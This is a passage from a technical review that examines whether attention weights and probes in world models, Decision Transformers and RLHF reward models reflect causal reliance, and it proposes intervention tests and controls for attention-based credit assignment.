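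Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in trained networks. Three copies of LeWorldModel had learned to predict videos of a simulated running robot. A probe could read the robot's current speed with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then made the same changes to the actions in the simulator and in the models and compared the effects on speed five steps later. The models' predicted effects had an R² between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than assuming that the actions had no effect. The models' internal features changed in roughly the right direction overall, but the part that encodes speed changed in a nearly unrelated direction and by 1.7 to 2.6 times too much. Five copies of another model did better, with an R² close to 0.

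Neither study tested IRIS, but both show why Zhang's probe results do not establish whether IRIS uses the ball's position correctly when it predicts the next frame.

Two other studies from 2026 edited a dynamics model once and then let it continue on its own. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They added a vector to its hidden state to change one object's velocity, let the model predict 12 more steps, and compared the result with no edit, a random edit and an edit meant for a different target. Velocity edits passed these tests. Position edits failed the specificity tests, which the researchers would have missed if they had only checked that the predictions changed.

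Yao, Wang and colleagues (*RolloutFaith*, 2026) studied three world models, including STORM, a transformer. After each model had predicted four steps alone, they replaced an internal activation with the one computed from the real frame. In STORM, this improved the current prediction by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the task, and predictions over the next eight steps by an average of 3 to 9 points.

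To find out what carried the improvement forward, they restored parts of the model to their unedited values one step later. In STORM, restoring either the latent state or the stored transformer history removed much, but not all, of the effect. A transformer can therefore keep the effect of a change in two places at once. If a researcher alters a reward in TWM but leaves the stored vectors of later tokens unchanged, those vectors may still contain the old reward.

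### Two Decision Transformers in gridworlds

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability 2.0*, Joseph Bloom analysed a Decision Transformer on a memory task. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end. The policy model has three layers with eight heads each and reads up to 26 tokens, or nine time steps. With a target return of 0.90, the agent usually walks to the matching object, and with a target of 0 it walks to the other one.

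In one first-layer head, with a target return of 0.90, state and action tokens attend to the agent's starting state, the only state that shows which object to look for. When Bloom changed the target return to 0, the state tokens still attended to the starting state, but later action and return tokens now attended to an earlier return token. A map of this head therefore describes the model under only one target return, even if the rest of the history is the same.

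Bloom then replaced the key with a ball in the starting observation. The difference between the two turns' scores moved from −0.07, close to neutral, to −8.28, strongly favoring a right turn. The model therefore relies on the object. Activation patching showed that this information moves directly from the starting state to the current state, where the model chooses its action. The attention and intervention results agree here, at least in the one situation Bloom presents. The changed input is also realistic, because an episode with a ball in that place and otherwise the same history could occur.

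The target return is harder to change realistically. The only reward comes at the end of an episode, so all the episode's return tokens are the same, and changing just one would create an impossible record. Bloom changed all of them, which moved the score difference from −0.07 to −5.10. Patching the feed-forward network in the middle layer undid 87% of this change, while patching the one in the last layer undid none. Bloom found this odd and suspected a mistake, but it may not be one, because the middle layer's output also reaches the prediction directly through the residual connection.

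Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes an earlier, smaller model in which a head can affect behavior through a token it does not attend to. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. The model has one layer with two heads and takes only two tokens as input, the return-to-go and the current state. When Bloom replaced one head's output with its average, without retraining, the agent walked into obstacles despite a high target return.

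When something is in front of the agent, this head attends to the state instead of the return. The state's value vector then lowers the score for moving forward if the object is an obstacle. The return token's value vector would have raised that score, so not attending to it also helps stop the agent. An attention map would show only a high weight on the state. Bloom regards the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence.

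### A Sudoku transformer

Attention and intervention results agree most completely in a Sudoku model. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each token is a placement, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1, and the model solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged the attention weights from the token that marks the end of the clues and drew them on the Sudoku grid. Many heads in the middle layers concentrate on a single box or on a band of three rows or columns. They then calculated how much each head's output directly raises or lowers the score of every possible placement. A head that attends to a column applies the rule a Sudoku player would, for example lowering the score of a 7 everywhere in the column if it already contains one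 and raising the score if the 7 is missing.

If this account is right, removing a head should make illegal placements more likely only in that head's region. The researchers replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages, without retraining, and measured how much the scores of illegal placements changed.

| Head | Region it attends to | Change in its region | Change in a control region |
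|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

This is strong evidence because the hypothesis specified which scores would rise and where, and the control regions rule out general damage to the model. But it covers only three of the 64 heads, and the agreement is for regions of the grid averaged over many puzzles, not for the weight on a particular clue in one puzzle. Sudoku may also be an unusually favourable case because each clue appears only once in the input, whereas in Assault a frame and a reward may both reflect the same event.

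The evidence from probe directions is less clear. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes to detect whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box. They then shifted the hidden vectors of 300 boards to indicate that the model's preferred digit was already in place. In the middle of the network, this lowered the score of the preferred placement by about 25 points, from an average of 16.8, and changed the model's first choice in more than 99% of cases.

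However, the same intervention at the earliest layer also changed the first choice in 99% of cases, with a drop of 14 points, although the researchers found that a stable representation of the board appears only at layer 4. The changed choices are therefore weak evidence that the model uses this representation. The larger drop in the middle layers is better evidence, but judging it would require a comparison with random shifts of the same length.

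### Edited Atari scenes

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the kinds of claims that researchers make from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter for an agent's decision. They surveyed the literature and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited such maps as evidence. Only three had further experimental evidence, and none of the nine claims based on attention maps did.

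For their own experiments, they used a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can edit the game state and the game then draws the matching frame. Blurring part of the screen, by comparison, produces an image that the game would never draw. Their agent was a convolutional network, and they used three kinds of saliency map, none based on attention.

A saliency map of an agent playing Breakout highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, consistent with the popular claim that agents learn to dig a tunnel and aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they moved them to the right, it became more so. Mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the map, so the map evidently depended on more than the presence of a tunnel. Testing the claim about aiming would require measuring where the agent sends the ball after each edit.

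In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or replacing it with random ones. All four edits lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, so the agent relied on the display. But the score's salience hardly changed, and its small changes had a correlation of at most 0.27 with the loss of reward. The saliency map identified a relevant input but didn't show how much a particular change to it would matter. The agent may also have lost some reward because a score that jumps around was unfamiliar.

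The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found at most a weak correlation between distance and salience, although the claim had looked right to them when they watched the game. This was enough to refute the claim without an intervention, but moving the enemies also confirmed that distance had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the researcher intended. Editing the game to change a past reward in TWM would be one. If a shot misses an enemy instead of hitting it, the enemy remains in the later frames, so the model's prediction will change whether or not it uses the reward tokens. Testing whether TWM uses past rewards therefore requires changing the reward token itself.

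### A test for past rewards in TWM

The test would use a trained TWM and recorded play from Assault. A researcher would select windows with a positive reward several steps in the past, set that reward token to 0, and keep all states, actions and other rewards the same. TWM samples its latent states from a distribution, so the original and edited windows must use the same samples. The researcher would then recompute the vectors at every later position and compare the two windows' predictions at the current action.

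TWM predicts the next reward as an average, r̂, and the next latent state as probabilities for 32 variables. With a prime for the altered version, the two effects are

Δ_reward = |r̂′ − r̂|

Δ_state = Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p′_m)

where p_m is the predicted distribution of variable m. Compensation between heads is less of a concern here than when a researcher removes a single head.

These numbers mean little without comparisons:

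| Comparison | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Shift the same token's vector equally far in random directions | whether the model responds to the reward or to any disturbance |
| Remove an equally large reward, equally far back, that received little attention in another window | whether attention predicts the effect |
| Replace a past state with one from another moment of the same episode | how large the effect of an informative input is |
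| Change the reward only by TWM's typical prediction error | whether reliance on rewards matters in imagined play |

The last comparison also helps with a problem that the test can't avoid. After the change, the frames may show a destroyed enemy alongside a reward of zero, which never happens in real play, and the model could be responding to that mismatch. Small changes are less unusual, because in imagined play TWM takes its own predicted rewards as input, and a prediction of 0.8 instead of 1 is presumably common. The mismatch is therefore an unlikely explanation if the effect grows steadily from small changes to large ones, but it is harder to rule out if the effect appears only when the whole reward is removed.

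A change in the prediction could also be a change for no good reason. The recordings contain the next state and reward that actually followed, so one can check how much probability the model gives them in each version:

benefit = ln p(actual outcome | real reward) − ln p(actual outcome | altered reward)

If the average benefit is positive, the past reward helps the model predict the game. If it is about zero while Δ_state is large, the model relies on the reward, but the reward doesn't improve its predictions on average. The researcher could also run both versions for several more steps with the same actions and random numbers, as Yao and colleagues did, because a small difference may grow.

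Neighbouring windows overlap, so the uncertainty should be calculated over episodes rather than windows, and the test should be repeated on several training runs.

If altering the highly attended rewards has no more effect than random shifts, Robine and colleagues were wrong about what their map confirms, at least for the windows tested. If it has a clear effect, and altering rewards with little attention has much less, they were right and the attention weights were a useful guide. If altering either kind of reward has the same clear effect, TWM does use past rewards, as they claimed, but the high attention weights in the map were not evidence for it.

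## Using attention weights to assign credit

Some researchers use attention weights to train agents rather than to explain them. They treat a high weight as a sign that a step was important and give that step a larger share of the reward. If the agent then learns better, the weights must contain useful information, though not necessarily about which inputs the model relies on.

These methods address the problem of credit assignment. Suppose an episode of four steps earns 10 points, all at the end. Many learning algorithms credit each action with the rewards that follow it, so all four actions get 10, even if only the second one mattered. Reward redistribution instead gives each step t a share w_t of the return G:

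r_t = w_t G, with w_1 + … + w_T = 1

With weights of 0, 1, 0 and 0, the first two actions get a credit of 10 and the last two get nothing. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so the best policy does not change as long as future rewards are not discounted. This holds for any weights that add up to 1, even random ones, so good weights only make the best policy easier to learn.

### Hindsight PRIOR

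Verma and Metcalf introduced a method called Hindsight PRIOR in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. It is designed for tasks without a ready-made reward function. A person compares two short segments of behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict a higher total reward for the preferred one. If the predicted totals are Ĝ_0 and Ĝ_1, the model's probability that the person prefers the first segment is

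exp(Ĝ_0) / (exp(Ĝ_0) + exp(Ĝ_1))

Only the totals matter here. A reward model that predicts 5, 0 and 1 for three steps fits the comparison exactly as well as one that predicts 2, 2 and 2. With few comparisons, training may therefore settle on the wrong rewards. Hindsight PRIOR uses attention to choose among them:

1. Train an adapted TWM on the agent's experience. Verma and Metcalf removed the predictors for the reward and the discount, which left only the prediction of the next state. They also left out the reward tokens, partly because they considered the results of Robine and colleagues inconclusive on whether TWM needs them.
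2. Feed in a segment, usually of 50 steps, and record the attention weights for the prediction of the state that follows it.
3. Add up the weights on each step's state and action, and average the sum over the L layers: α_t = (1/L) Σ_l (weight on s_t in layer l + weight on a_t in layer l).
4. Multiply by the predicted return to get a target for each step: target_t = α_t Ĝ.
5. Train the reward model on the preference loss plus λ times the mean squared difference between its predicted rewards and these targets.

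Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and three locomotion tasks from DeepMind Control, with five runs each. A score of 1 means the agent did as well over the course of training as one that received the true rewards. Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on MetaWorld and 0.59 on DeepMind Control, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE, the method it extends. The gain varied a lot between tasks. The score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for a running robot but fell from 0.66 to 0.65 for a four-legged one.

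Verma and Metcalf motivate the method by arguing that people who judge behaviour attend only to the steps they need, and that these steps are similar to the ones a world model needs to predict the future. They acknowledge that different people may find different states important. But their experiments can't test this assumption about people, because the comparisons came from a program, which added up the true rewards of all the steps in each segment and preferred the segment with the higher total. A match between the weights and human attention therefore can't explain why the agents learned faster.

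### The controls for Hindsight PRIOR

With uniform weights in place of attention, the method did about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly better on some tasks. This is good evidence that the attention weights contain useful information that a uniform split lacks.

A preference for recent steps probably can't explain the difference. The reward model receives a state and an action, but not their position in the segment. If attention depended only on position, the same state would get a high target at the end of one segment and a low target at the start of another. A model trained on squared error would learn roughly the average of these targets, which is what it would learn from uniform weights. The useful part of the weights therefore presumably depends on what happens at each step.

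In another variant, Verma and Metcalf rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1 and then applied a softmax, which they describe as amplifying the differences. But a softmax over numbers between 0 and 1 can't make one weight more than e (about 2.7) times another, so no step out of 50 can get more than about 5% of the total. If the original weights were more uneven than that, this variant flattened them. The results were about the same, so the exact sizes of the weights seem to matter little.

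When they made λ very large, so that the attention targets dominated, the agent learned nothing. They conclude that focusing rewards on important states is not enough. But the agent would learn nothing even with perfect importance scores. A reward model that predicts 0 everywhere has a predicted return of 0, so all its targets are 0 and it matches them exactly. The targets only divide up the predicted return and contain no information about which segment is better.

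Verma and Metcalf's attention map from Montezuma's Revenge highlights the launch from the platform, which they interpret as a critical event that summarises the whole jump to the rope. However, they define critical events only loosely, so they could have interpreted high attention to the rope or the edge of the platform the same way. The training results come from the robot tasks, so the map can't explain them.

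### Attention-Based Credit

Language models have a similar credit problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on human comparisons scores a complete response, and the language model receives this score r only after the last token. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed Attention-Based Credit, which divides the score according to the reward model's own attention. They take the weights in the last layer at the position where the model computes the score, average them over heads and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. Token i then receives

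r_i = β α_i r

and the last token also receives the remaining (1 − β) r. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score to redistribute.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new rewards is also best under the original score. The proof doesn't depend on where the weights come from, so it is not evidence that attention identifies the right tokens. The evidence comes from three tasks. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

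| Task | Attention weights | Uniform weights | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

Attention made a large difference for film reviews but no clear difference for summaries. In dialogue, uniform weights achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point improvement, so most of the benefit came from giving rewards at every token. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model's responses to the standard model's 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues don't report this comparison for uniform weights.

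They also tried the attention weights of the language model that writes the response. On film reviews, these weights worked slightly better than uniform weights and about as well as a single reward at the end. So the choice of model matters, and the useful weights came from the network that computes the score, as one would expect if they partly reflect what the score depends on.

But attention weights can also give credit to the wrong tokens. In an example from *SCAR* (2025), Attention-Based Credit gives much of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. By the last layer, the full stop's position may hold information about the whole response, so high attention to it could make sense for the reward model. For training, though, this allocation is almost the same as a single reward at the end. SCAR instead uses Shapley values, which measure how much each part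 of the response adds to the score, averaged over different combinations of the other parts. Shapley values can be negative, whereas attention gives every token a reward of the same sign, even if the response has both good and bad parts. Responses from the model trained with SCAR won 54.9% of comparisons with those from the model trained with Attention-Based Credit.

### ARES

Attention-Based Credit needs a reward model trained on human judgements. For agents in games and robotics, researchers can instead train a transformer to predict the return of an episode. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) trains one to output a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. The transformer multiplies each step's vector by a learned importance weight between 0 and 1. A simulated walker scored 3,217 with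 these rewards and 266 with its whole reward given at the end. The transformer did best, but a feed-forward network without attention also beat the single reward at the end, so attention can explain only part of the improvement.

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, proposed ARES, which extracts the rewards after training. Its transformer has one layer with one head, and each token combines a state and an action. If f stands for everything the network computes after attention, the predicted return is

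Ĝ = f(α_1 v_1 + … + α_T v_T)

where the α_t are the weights in the last row of the attention matrix and the v_t are the value vectors. To get the reward for step t, ARES keeps that step's weight, sets the others in the row to zero and reads off the output:

r_t = f(α_t v_t)

This comes closer to measuring reliance than the weight alone does, because it includes the value vector and the network's response to it. With only one layer, the value vector can't contain information from other steps. However, f is not linear, so a step can have a different effect alone than in the full episode. If the predicted return is high only when the agent both picks up a key and reaches a door, each step alone may get no reward.

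The rewards therefore need not add up to the return, and Holmes and Chi point out that ARES has no theoretical guarantee. In their example of a grid world with a bonus at the goal, the agent may keep re-entering a state before the goal instead of finishing if that state gets a positive reward.

The tests of ARES covered 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, with ten runs each. When the transformer learned from recordings of an agent in training, the new agent did well in ten combinations, often coming close to an agent given the true immediate rewards. When the transformer learned from recordings of random play, the new agent did better in seven combinations than an agent given a single reward at the end, about as well in four and worse in two.

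This result is impressive for such poor data, but it doesn't show how much attention contributed. The baselines were the single reward, the true rewards and two other algorithms, and didn't include a uniform split of the return. Holmes and Chi argue that replacing α_t with 1 would discard information from the attention calculation. Comparing agents trained with and without that replacement would test their claim directly.

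### Useful weights and faithful weights

In Hindsight PRIOR, attention weights could be useful for assigning credit without reflecting what the world model's predictions rely on. If a robot's state includes its velocities, its next state depends only on the current state and action. If the world model has learned this perfectly, a faithful importance score would give all the weight to the last step of every segment. But in this method, weights that depend only on position work like a uniform split, which did no better than PEBBLE. In this idealised case, attention can therefore beat uniform weights only if it does not faithfully measure what the prediction relies on.

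The weights might instead be useful because unusual moments attract attention, such as when the robot arm touches a window it has to open. These moments are often close to a reward, whether or not the world model needs them for its prediction. Reliance is a more plausible explanation for Attention-Based Credit, because its reward model computes the score that the method divides up.

### Controls that separate the explanations

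A fair control must keep the total reward or the total weight fixed. *ARCA* (2026) makes all token weights add up to 1 so that a better result can't come from larger updates. This control matters for methods such as the one in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which traces attention through a language model and scales up the training signal for the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. If the other tokens keep their original signal, the updates become larger overall.

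*AttnSR* (2026) compares attention weights with weights that simply increase with time, to test whether rewarding later steps more is enough. Its language-model agents carry out household tasks in a text world. The method traces attention backwards from the final step and gives earlier steps positive rewards if the outcome was better than average and negative ones if it was worse. Success rose from 91.2% to 97.1% with this method and to 92.3% with the time-based weights. However, the time-based control also lacked a component that shrinks the rewards when attention is spread out or the layers disagree, and each method was trained only once. The researchers treat attention as a heuristic, not as evidence of causal contribution.

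Another control shuffles the weights among the steps of each episode. If the agent still learns equally well, the benefit comes from having uneven rewards and not from which steps get them. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching weights to the right positions was important for its method, but its weights come from gradients rather than attention.

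None of these controls measures reliance. For that, researchers need ablation-based scores, which Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use to train language models on mathematics. They define a token's importance as the change in a trained reward model's score when a neutral token replaces it, and estimate this change from a gradient:

R(original) − R(token i replaced) ≈ ∇R · (e_i − e_neutral)

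where e_i is the token's input vector and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to it. Giving every token the reward of its reasoning step led to an average accuracy of 50.6%, and adding the ablation-based weights raised this to 53.8%. With a token that marks the end of a turn as the replacement, accuracy was only 50.3%, so a poor choice of replacement can remove the whole benefit.

One could compute ablation scores for the world model in Hindsight PRIOR by replacing each past step and measuring how much the predicted next state changes. If the attention weights help because they reflect how much the model relies on each step, they should agree with these scores, and the agents should gain most on tasks where the agreement is closest. Training a second group of agents on the ablation scores would show whether those scores help too.

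But a more faithful signal does not always train a better model. When Wu and colleagues kept the sign of each token's effect, distinguishing tokens that lowered the score from those that raised it, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.6%, even though the signed scores contain more information about how the reward model responds to each token.
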